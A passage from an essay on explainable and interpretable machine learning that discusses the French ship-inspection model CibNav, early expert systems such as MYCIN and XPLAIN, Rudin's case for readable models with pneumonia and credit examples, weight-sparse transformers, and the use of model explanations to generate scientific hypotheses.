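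The disagreement probably comes from confusing the training with its result. Training involves many small trees, and few people could follow it. But the finished model consists of curves and tables, and anyone who has them can look up a ship's values and add them together. With only a few inputs, the model is simple enough to understand, so it meets Rudin's definition of a black box only if its owner keeps it secret.

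Those who favour interpretable models can therefore count CibNav as a success for their approach. This weakens Pégny's conclusion that a black box can be easier to explain than a white box. It would be more accurate to say that the EBM was easier to read than a very deep tree. Pégny also does not say what kind of model gave length too much weight, so we cannot tell whether the inspectors corrected an opaque model or a readable one.

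His main argument still holds, because it concerns when developers explain a model and to whom. A GAM trained on biased reports would show a clear, exact and misleading curve for length. Loridant needed to show it to someone who knew the captains, early enough to act on the answer.

### The pipeline, repeated

A defender of the pipeline can accept all of this and still argue that CibNav is just the pipeline run several times. The developers built a model, explained it, listened to the inspectors and built another, following the usual order in each round. Ribeiro and colleagues already allow explanations to feed back into development in this way.

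Much of this is right. Nothing at CibNav counts against post-hoc methods as such, since developers could run LIME after every round of training and show the results to inspectors. But in the pipeline Pégny criticises, explanations don't feed back into development. Once the defender adds that feedback, the two sides agree on Pégny's central point, and his phrase "a radically different picture" seems too strong for their remaining disagreement.

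Repeating the three steps does not remove all of the difference between explaining a model during development and explaining it afterward. Repeating them on the same data would have produced another model of accident reports. The inspectors' comments concerned whether those reports were reliable and which facts about a ship the developers should collect, and both matters are decided before the first step. The need to explain was also a standard for choosing among models, so it was already present when building began. The defender can add arrows to the diagram to cover these cases, but a project manager who follows it will then have to involve inspectors from the start and reserve money for new data, which a manager who plans to explain the model at the end would not do. Repeating the steps is also possible only for those who can rebuild the model, so a hospital that bought its device can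 go through them only once.

### CibNav in use

The inspection reform took several years to implement. According to the Commission centrale de sécurité's *Projet de refonte de la division 130* (2023), a decree of 30 December 2020 provided for permits of unlimited duration for ships under 24 metres, apart from passenger ships, and replaced their periodic visits with targeted ones. Officials hoped to replace 5,753 periodic visits a year with 3,449 targeted ones. The Direction de la mer Sud océan Indien, a regional office, told shipowners that from 1 January 2022 a ship that passed its periodic visit would receive a permit with no expiry date. The detailed rules, published in August 2023, give the owner of a targeted ship three months to have it inspected, according to DIRM Nord Atlantique-Manche Ouest's *Fiche d’information relative à la division 130 publiée le 24 août 2023* (2023).

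CFDT-UFETAM (2024) reported that targeted visits were being held back because CibNav's data did not match those in GINA, the software officials use for ships' permits and visits. The reform has nevertheless lasted, and in July 2026 the Commission centrale de sécurité (2026) was adjusting the rules on inspectors' qualifications to take better account of targeted visits.

According to *L'IA comme outil du désengagement de l'État* (2025), a study in the French journal *Multitudes*, the new system left the decision to inspect with the inspectors and demanded more of them. This fits Pégny's picture of inspectors as active participants, but more involvement can also mean more work and more risk. The union CFDT-UFETAM warned in *Responsabilités des ISN* (2021) that an inspector who signed an unlimited permit could face serious legal consequences. Loridant had hoped that explanations would help inspectors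 defend their decisions, but the study's finding does not settle whether they did.

The model may have changed too. The code repository also lists bambi and PyMC, two Bayesian statistics packages that the EBM does not need. The developers may have tried another method or only installed the tools for it.

Pégny argues that the "ultimate" thing to explain is the model together with the data it receives in use. A prediction about a ship is a claim about the future, so we understand it fully only when we can compare it with what happens. The hardest question for a developer may be why a model that did well in testing behaves differently afterwards, and no analysis of the model alone can answer it. Pégny means "ultimate" in a political sense, because the model and its deployment data together represent the effects of deployment on people. He thinks studying the model and its training data is just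 as important scientifically.

Pégny contrasts CibNav with COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. He says nobody systematically gathered the later records of the people COMPAS had scored, so its users could not check its predictions. CibNav's inspectors were to enter their findings on a tablet, which would send them straight to a central database. Pégny suggests that officials should perhaps not use a predictive model for high-stakes decisions if they cannot collect such data. The later mismatch with GINA suggests that collecting data on a tablet was only part of the problem.

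The reform makes his point more pressing because it changes the data. Under periodic inspection, officials eventually saw every ship, but with targeting, a ship with a low score may go years without a visit. Inspectors then find no new anomalies on it, which helps keep its score low. In the ship formula, A = 0 once meant that inspectors had looked and found nothing serious, but it could come to mean that nobody has looked lately, even though the formula and its Shapley values would stay the same.

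Small ships are the most exposed to this. Since August 2023, owners of most ships under 12 metres have arranged their own out-of-water hull inspections, which officials used to carry out. Owners must also tell the authorities about any accident on board, so the accident data still depend on people who may prefer to say nothing. According to the inspectors, captains of these ships already reported too little. Officials could limit the damage by visiting some low-scoring ships at random and comparing what they find with the scores. Comparing CibNav's scores with later accidents would provide the evidence Pégny asks for, but the administration does not appear to have published such a comparison.

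The reform also relies on people who can tell when a score looks wrong. CFDT-UFETAM's *Réunion DGAMPA / OS* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in February 2026, the administration said overall staff numbers were fairly stable but qualifications had declined, notably among its highest-level ship inspectors. If that continues, fewer people will be able to give the kind of answer Loridant got about ship length.

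### Earlier lessons from expert systems

Researchers faced a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s with programs whose rules anyone could read. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford, used several hundred if-then rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. A doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information and see the rule it was evaluating, or ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used. These explanations were faithful because the program ran on those rules.

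William Clancey then tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His program GUIDON gave a student a case and compared her questions and hypotheses with the rules that MYCIN would use. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), Clancey concluded that the rules left out much of what a student needs. For example, one rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth. The rule omitted this reason because MYCIN could give correct advice without it. But a student who doesn't know the reason cannot judge whether the risk of stained teeth might be acceptable in a desperate case.

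MYCIN's rules also left out the strategy behind them. A rule about meningitis checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. This order kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but the rule didn't state this purpose. The order of the conditions in many rules reflected a doctor's plan for reaching a diagnosis, and MYCIN could display the order but not explain the plan. In Pégny's terms, it gave good descriptive explanations but almost no contrastive ones.

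A better tutor alone could not fix this, because the program did not contain the knowledge. Clancey and Reed Letsinger therefore reorganised MYCIN's medical knowledge in a new system, NEOMYCIN, which they described in 1981. They moved the strategy out of the medical rules and into separate "metarules" that mention no particular disease, such as a rule to consider a general class of illness before its members. They also stated causes and everyday facts separately. A teaching program could now show a student the general plan as well as its application to one patient. As at CibNav, the builders learned what their system lacked from an attempt to explain it to people outside the development team. But MYCIN was already complete, so a defender of the pipeline could call NEOMYCIN a second pass through it.

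William Swartout made explanation part of the building process. He worked with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The program lowered the dose for patients with too much calcium or too little potassium in their blood. It could describe this step but could not justify it, because its programmers had used the medical reason to write the code but had not included it in the code.

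In *XPLAIN* (1983), Swartout described a system that generated much of the advice program automatically and recorded how it did so. The system started from a general goal, such as giving the drug safely, and drew on two stores of knowledge. One held causal facts, such as that high calcium makes certain abnormal rhythms more likely. The other held general principles, such as that a doctor should give less of a drug if something about the patient makes its dangerous effects more likely. XPLAIN combined the two to produce the instruction to check calcium and adjust the dose. When a user asked why the program checked calcium, XPLAIN could use this record to give the medical reason.

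This method requires knowing the reasons before writing the program. There may be no such reason why a trained model's curve rises at 15 metres rather than 14. But people still choose the model's inputs, its training records and the outcome it predicts. CibNav's developers could record that crew turnover was suggested as a sign of tough conditions on board, and that inspectors distrusted the accident reports from small ships. Anyone who later asked why the model was designed that way could then find reasons that LIME or SHAP could not recover from the finished model.

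## The case for building a model that can be read directly

CibNav's developers switched to a more readable model partway through the project, after finding their deep decision tree hard to explain. Rudin wants developers to look for a readable model from the start if a decision can do serious harm, as in bail, parole and medicine. What people can read and use differs by field, so she gives no single definition of an interpretable model. It may be a short list of rules, a table of points, or a model whose predicted risk cannot fall when a certain input rises.

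### Rudin's three premises

Her first premise is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. Her second is that people who rely on these explanations can't tell where the errors are. If an explaining model matches the black box's predictions for 90 per cent of defendants, a judge reading one defendant's explanation doesn't know whether that defendant is among the other 10 per cent. The third premise is that developers can often find an interpretable model that predicts about as well. If so, using the black box exposes people to misleading explanations with little or no gain in accuracy.

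The first premise is true of explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but many explanations don't do this. The letter to the shipowner said that the authority would not inspect the ship if its record were clean, which was exactly right. Rudin objects that explanations of this kind leave out too much. She shows two heat maps of the parts of a dog photograph that a network relied on, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so neither shows what the network did with those parts. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, gives an example from lending. A bank may refuse an applicant for having too many open accounts, although its model approved someone else with just as many.

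A summary of any model leaves something out, but the reader of a readable model can look up the rest. This matters when a judge has to weigh something the model ignores. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks have a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each fact, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent for a model with three inputs.

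The argument depends most on the third premise. If a black box saved many more lives than any readable model could, a hospital might sensibly accept imperfect explanations.

### Why an accurate and readable model might exist

Rudin's reason for the third premise is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, not that nature is simple. She calls the models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

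The ship formula, 2L + 3A + 4LA, shows how this can happen. The authority inspects ships that score 5 or more, and only a long ship with past anomalies reaches that score. Suppose it instead gave one point for being long and one for having past anomalies, and inspected every ship with two points. The scores would be different, but the authority would inspect the same ships.

The argument is most plausible for outcomes that are hard to predict. Nobody can foresee every unpaid loan, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and a variety of other models will make about as many. If nearly perfect prediction is possible, fewer models will come close to the best, and all of them may be complicated. Rudin offers the argument as a reason to expect that readable models exist, but warns that they may be hard to find. The argument also implies that a readable model is limited evidence about the world,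 since an equally accurate model might use different inputs.

One way to find a short model is to reward brevity in training. CORELS, an algorithm for learning lists of if-then rules, looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list could take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. On data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates on these data were similar to those of COMPAS.

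Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The fact that three rules matched this secret model is a good reason not to buy it, but is little evidence of what a complex machine learning model could achieve. Rudin also cites studies of recidivism in which standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate.

### The pneumonia model

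In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

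Another method in the project learned an if-then rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that it brought their risk below average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression.

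Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, which recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. They trained a GA²M, the same kind of model that CibNav's developers chose, on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model had 56 terms, one for each input and one for each of ten pairs of inputs. Each term adds to or subtracts from a risk score. A patient at the baseline score of about −2.2 has a 10 per cent risk of dying, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which raises the risk to about 23 per cent or more.

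The graph of the asthma term clearly showed asthma lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues say that an expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. They set each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the other predictions. Redrawing takes medical judgement, because most of the asthma patients in the data had received intensive care and their records cannot show how many would have died without it. The paper describes these repairs but does not report that any doctors made them.

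Other graphs looked suspicious too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the 1990s project had missed both. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the people who prepared the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

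A reader still has to decide which patterns are faults, and that depends on how people will use the model. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. Insurers want to predict who will die given the usual care, but a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know which patients would die without that care.

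The paper also compares AUCs on this task and on a second one, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A random forest averages many decision trees, and LogitBoost adds up many small ones.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
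| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M was the most accurate model on pneumonia and practically equal to the best on the second task. The comparison includes no neural network, but in the 1990s the neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the GA²M. The figures are also for the model before any correction to its asthma term. Correcting that term would probably lower the measured AUC while making the model safer, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

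### The credit-scoring competition

In 2018, the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American credit-scoring company, challenged researchers to build an explainable model to predict who would fail to repay a loan. Rudin says the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Chen and colleagues, who built a readable model instead, say FICO asked for explanations of the model and of single predictions, but not necessarily for a model that people could read.

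Their model sorts 23 facts about an applicant into ten groups, such as the length of the credit history. Each group has a small table of points that gives a probability of default, and the model combines the ten probabilities into a final one. FICO wanted some inputs to push the risk in only one direction, so the points for each of those inputs only rise or only fall as the input increases. For example, an "external risk estimate" below 64 adds 1.799 points, and one from 64 to 70 adds 1.017. The points keep falling until an estimate of 81 or more subtracts 1.094.

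The model's designers later tested it against many others in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). The readable model classified 73.8 per cent of applicants correctly, with an AUC of 0.806. XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, reached 73.2 per cent and 0.800, and the best neural network reached 73.1 per cent and 0.800. These differences are small, given that the readable model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points across the ten test samples.

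How the designers prepared the data made a bigger difference. They had cut each input into ranges, and XGBoost scored only 70.9 per cent when it used the original numbers. This supports Rudin's view that good inputs matter more than the choice of algorithm. But the same people built the readable model, chose the ranges and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. About half the people in the data defaulted, and no model classified three quarters of the whole group correctly. The Rashomon argument is most plausible when outcomes are this hard to predict.

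According to FICO, the competition's winning team scored highest on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the prediction, and on how quickly the data scientist could get through them. The competition did not test whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* reports that IBM Research came first and a New York University team second. The Duke team won a separate recognition prize. A FICO vice-president concluded that complex algorithms "can also be explainable", a very different lesson from Rudin's.

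### Other data in tables

Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data, such as loan and hospital records, provided each input column means something to a person. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and correcting the data brought much larger gains.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on many inputs acting together. A GA²M can represent the joint effect of length and anomalies, but it could not exactly represent a risk that rises only for ships that are long, old and short of crew. The paper also says that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, and that boosted trees generally beat deep networks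 on such data. A fair test of a readable model therefore has to include boosted trees.

*XNNTab* (2025) offers evidence for both sides. It describes a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. The network matched black boxes on some datasets and fell slightly below XGBoost on one. The older interpretable models were therefore giving up some accuracy, but the new network recovered most of it, so the loss came from those particular models and not from interpretability itself.

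The choice among readable models also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. No ranking held across datasets for sorting cases into categories. A developer who tries one readable method and finds it inaccurate may have picked the wrong one. The study also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

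### Images and named concepts

Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage with images, where a single pixel means nothing to a reader. She and her colleagues built a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, then weights the similarities and adds them up to reach its answer. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble typical examples. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but the network learned its own measure of similarity.

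Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts from an image, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. A person can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. The first step still uses a deep network, so only the second is easy to read.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that its models were about as accurate as ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading arthritis in knee X-rays. On the X-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data performed much like an ordinary network trained on all of it. But people had to label the concepts in the training images, so the bottleneck model also learned from information that the ordinary network didn't have.

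A model's concept predictions may be less accurate than they look. The 2020 bird experiment gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, whatever the photograph showed. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), models trained this way predict 94.6 per cent of those labels correctly but only 81.1 per cent of the labels for individual photographs. Models trained on the individual labels scored no better on them, at 80.0 per cent, so those labels seem to be harder to predict. The paper describes the two sets of labels as substantially consistent, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know what is in a particular photograph. Labels shared by a whole species may also reward a network for recognising the species first and then listing its usual traits, in which case the explanation would reverse the order in which the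 network worked.

### Language models with few connections

Language models are a harder case. Most are transformers, networks with millions or billions of weights that each set how strongly one unit affects another. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI in which almost every weight is zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a full network and gradually kept fewer weights, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

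The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected units that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

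One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a piece of text. Python accepts single or double marks but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. One unit in the circuit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that carries information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

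Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit, because nobody had pointed out the mistake to them beforehand.

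Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

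The measurements here show a trade-off between readability and performance. This doesn't refute Rudin, who denies only that such a trade-off is necessary and makes her strongest claims about tabular data. But because of the trade-off, people who want a language model that is both readable and capable don't have one.

Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its units and those of an ordinary network. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. But a sparse model used this way becomes an explanation of another model, so developers again have to ask whether the two match.

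*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach by testing whether single weights make sense on their own. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights made sense in weight-sparse models, including a coding model from Gao and colleagues' work, far more than in an ordinary network. Researchers might eventually be able to read such a model without first choosing a task, although they would have to examine a great many weights.

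### Size and the reader

A model can have a readable form and still be too big to read. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission had 4,456 terms, and they showed only the six most important ones for each of three patients. They acknowledge that experts cannot carefully examine that many terms, so a dangerous one like the asthma term could go unnoticed. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and by that standard even the pneumonia model's 56 terms are too many. CibNav's tree, with a depth of 49, was also too big to read.

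Caruana and colleagues reply that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, and that software can sort them by their effect. The sorted list looks like a feature attribution, but its numbers are the ones the model added up to make its prediction. This helps a doctor with one patient more than someone searching the whole model for faults. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits in the language models by hand, and each took about a day, even after software had removed the rest of the network. They admit that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

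Readability also depends on who is reading and what they want to know. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 100. One group saw the complete points table of a readable model, one saw Shapley values for a neural network, one saw counterfactuals for the same network, and one saw no explanation. The two models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.8. Participants then answered two test questions of each kind, so the average score for each kind could range from 0 to 2.

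| Question | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this fact count for or against you? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Which change to your request would help? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What if another fact were different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The points table was best for choosing a change and for predicting new results. It showed the effect of other values for all six facts, whereas the counterfactuals did so only for the loan's amount and length, and the Shapley values for none. Shapley values were better for learning which facts had counted against the applicant, although people could also have worked that out from the points table. The algorithm used only six facts, and a table for FICO's 23 would be harder to use. Duke's team seems to have expected this, because it added short summaries to its readable model. From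 one of them, an applicant learns that the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people in the data who share two of her characteristics.

### What would settle the accuracy question

Whether an interpretable model can match a black box's accuracy depends on the data, so someone has to test it for each use. Rudin has proposed two rules that would encourage such tests. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin expects the threat of criticism to make organisations try those methods properly, but a company selling a black box benefits if the interpretable model performs poorly.

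A better test would have an independent team build the readable model with the same data, time and computing power as the team building the black box. Both teams should be free to correct records and add inputs, because Rudin claims that readable models gain accuracy this way, and a comparison on a fixed dataset cannot test that claim. The organisers should compare the models on later cases from actual use. They would also need to check that the recorded outcome matches what people will use the model to predict. On the pneumonia records, for example, a model that had learned to send asthma patients home would have scored better than one that had not. Before seeing any results, the people responsible for the decision should say how much accuracy they would give up for a model they can read.

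A readable model that matched the black box under these conditions would settle the question for that use. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the team might have missed a good model. CORELS can reduce this doubt for short rule lists. It finds the best list for a chosen λ, so the team can see how much training accuracy even that list gives up. Larger kinds of model, such as the sparse transformers, have no comparable guarantee, so a disappointing result may only mean that nobody has yet found a good way to train them.

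## The case for treating explanation as part of a scientific investigation

Even a model that people can read may be wrong about the world. Some philosophers of science therefore treat explanations of models as a source of hypotheses that researchers still have to test. As in the pipeline view, developers may train a black box first and researchers may explain it afterwards with tools such as SHAP, but these philosophers reject the idea that the explanation is the end product. In the ship example, the Shapley value of 4 for length would be a reason to check, perhaps in rescue records, whether long ships really have more accidents.

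### Three uses in exploration

*The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020) describes three ways that explaining a model can help scientists explore a subject.

One use of explanation is to find out what a model has learned to track. Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts diseases from patients' records, may have picked up causes of disease, or it may be relying on the fact that doctors test some patients more often than others. SHAP could rank the inputs behind a prediction of type 2 diabetes. Zednik and Boelsen would find it reassuring if weight and family background ranked highest, but would worry if age did, because they treat it as a spurious correlate. Doctors generally regard age as a risk factor, so judging the ranking requires medical knowledge. The ranking might also include something nobody had connected with diabetes. In the later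 journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zednik and Boelsen call this use refining the target phenomenon, because it can change what researchers think they are studying.

Explanations can also suggest causes to investigate. Excess weight contributes to diabetes, but many overweight people never develop it. Zednik and Boelsen imagine applying a counterfactual tool to Deep Patient and finding that the predicted risk falls most when a patient both loses weight and no longer has sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. Researchers could then test whether excess weight causes diabetes only in combination with apnea. Zednik and Boelsen stress that such inferences are insecure. Deep Patient does not determine who gets diabetes, so a change that lowers its predicted risk may not lower the patient's actual risk. A bank's model, by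 contrast, sets the credit score itself, so if it gives a higher score for a higher income, earning more will raise the score.

Their third use is to generate hypotheses about mechanisms, which a real experiment illustrates. Cichy and colleagues (2016) showed 118 photographs of objects to people and to a neural network trained to recognise objects. They measured how differently each layer of the network responded to each of the 6,903 possible pairs of photographs. They did the same for brain activity, using one kind of scan to locate it and another to time it, and then correlated the network's differences with the brain's. The correlation is high if, for example, a layer and a brain region both respond similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a car. The network's layers matched the stages of human vision in order, and the comparison suggested that the parietal cortex, towards the top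 and back of the brain, helps to categorise objects. But two systems can group photographs in the same way through different steps, so the result is better evidence about what the brain represents than about how it computes those representations.

### Boge and Mosig's two theses

Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that explanations of a model can help scientists understand a phenomenon if those explanations are part of a wider research process. They also argue that researchers should make the resulting hypotheses testable, as they would any other scientific explanation.

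The first thesis seems to conflict with Rudin's point that explanations in this field concern how a model works and not how the world works. Boge and Mosig reply that her description fits only a narrow sense of "explainable AI". In a broader sense, the field also studies what it is about the world that allows a model to predict well. In particle physics, for example, giving networks extra quantities calculated from physical laws hardly improved their performance, but removing the same kind of information from the data made performance collapse. So the networks had already been extracting that information from the data, although neither test showed how. LIME can serve either purpose, depending on whether the user wants to know about the model or the data.

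The second thesis addresses a problem familiar from evolutionary biology. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that some biologists assume every trait evolved because it was useful, and that with enough effort one can always invent a use. The same problem arises when SHAP ranks an input highly, because a specialist can usually think of some reason why it might matter.

Boge and Mosig therefore want a hypothesis to predict something that its rivals do not. They borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E, given what researchers already know:

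explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H if E occurs. The measure runs from −1, where H perfectly explains the absence of E, to 1, where H perfectly explains E. The best way to test H against a rival is to look for evidence on which H scores close to 1 and the rival scores close to −1.

### From Shapley values to a hypothesis about caffeine

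Their main example comes from pharmacology. Drugs act by binding to large molecules in the body, called targets. Some compounds bind to two targets, which can be useful in treatment, and chemists would like to know why. Feldmann and Bajorath (2021) trained models to separate dual-target from single-target compounds for one pair of targets, then tested them on other pairs, where they usually did no better than guessing. If any chemical structure makes compounds act on two targets, it probably differs from pair to pair.

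In a second study, Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021) looked for structures specific to each pair. They trained random forests on features recording which atoms and bonds a compound contains, and used Shapley values to find the features that contributed most to a "dual-target" prediction. They kept the features that recurred in many compounds and marked them on drawings of the molecules. In some compounds, the marked atoms formed a complete caffeine molecule within the larger one. The models also wrongly classified as dual-target almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which was further evidence that they relied on it.

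That conclusion is about the models. The chemical hypothesis is that the caffeine part of these compounds causes them to act on both targets. The alternative is that the pattern was an accident of the sample or came from something else in the molecules. To illustrate the measure with invented numbers, suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely at first. A new group of caffeine compounds has a 90 per cent chance of acting on both targets if caffeine is the cause, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. The caffeine hypothesis then has an explanatory power of 0.8 for that result, and the alternative has −0.8. Observing the result would raise the probability of the caffeine hypothesis from 50 to 90 per cent.

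Feldmann and colleagues found the laboratory evidence in the literature. Pretorius and colleagues (2008) had already tested a different group of caffeine derivatives, which acted on both monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the adenosine A2A receptor. These compounds were not in the models' sample, so the hypothesis was not based on them, but the explanation did not prompt the experiment.

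Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left, but the evidence seems weaker than that. The compounds that the models misclassified contained caffeine and were known to act on only one target, so containing caffeine is not enough to make a compound act on both. The 2008 study examined caffeine derivatives, so it cannot show how often similar compounds without caffeine act on both targets. Searching the literature for confirming results may also miss failures, which chemists are less likely to publish. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest better tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a compound or comparing large, varied groups of compounds with and without it.

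They are stricter about two examples from cancer research. Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise tumours in images of tissue and produced maps of the regions it relied on. They then stained the tissue to locate the tumours independently, and the results were consistent with the maps. This proper test confirmed what the network had recognised but revealed nothing new about cancer. In the other example, a network identified tumours with defective DNA repair, and its maps highlighted features that doctors already associated with that defect. The maps fitted the accepted mechanism but provided no new prediction that could test it.

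### Proximate and ultimate aims

Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that people who explain models have much the same immediate, or proximate, aim but different ultimate aims. He adapts the distinction from the biologist Ernst Mayr. The proximate cause of a warbler flying south on a particular day is the arrival of a cold front, while the ultimate causes include the lack of food in winter. The proximate aim of explaining a model is to make some aspect of it understandable, and the ultimate aim is whatever people want that understanding for.

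In medical practice, Boge says, the ultimate aim may be to get patients' consent to the most reliable treatment, or simply to save lives. Attendees at one conference had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of death and a robot with a 2 per cent risk that nobody could explain. All but one chose the human. In hiring, the ultimate aim may be accountability. A manager who can see that a system ranked an applicant last because she is a Black woman is responsible if he follows its recommendation. In science, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon, except where the subject is machine learning itself. (Pégny's "ultimate" thing to explain is a separate idea.)

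The distinction also affects how much harm an unfaithful explanation can do. A reassuring but false account of the robot surgeon might win patients' consent as effectively as a true one, so it would achieve Boge's medical aim while deceiving them. A scientist who tests every hypothesis would lose time and money on an unfaithful explanation, but the tests would keep her from accepting a false hypothesis based on it. She might even reach a true hypothesis by luck. How often explanations are unfaithful still matters to her, because laboratory tests are expensive.

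### True of the model, false of the world

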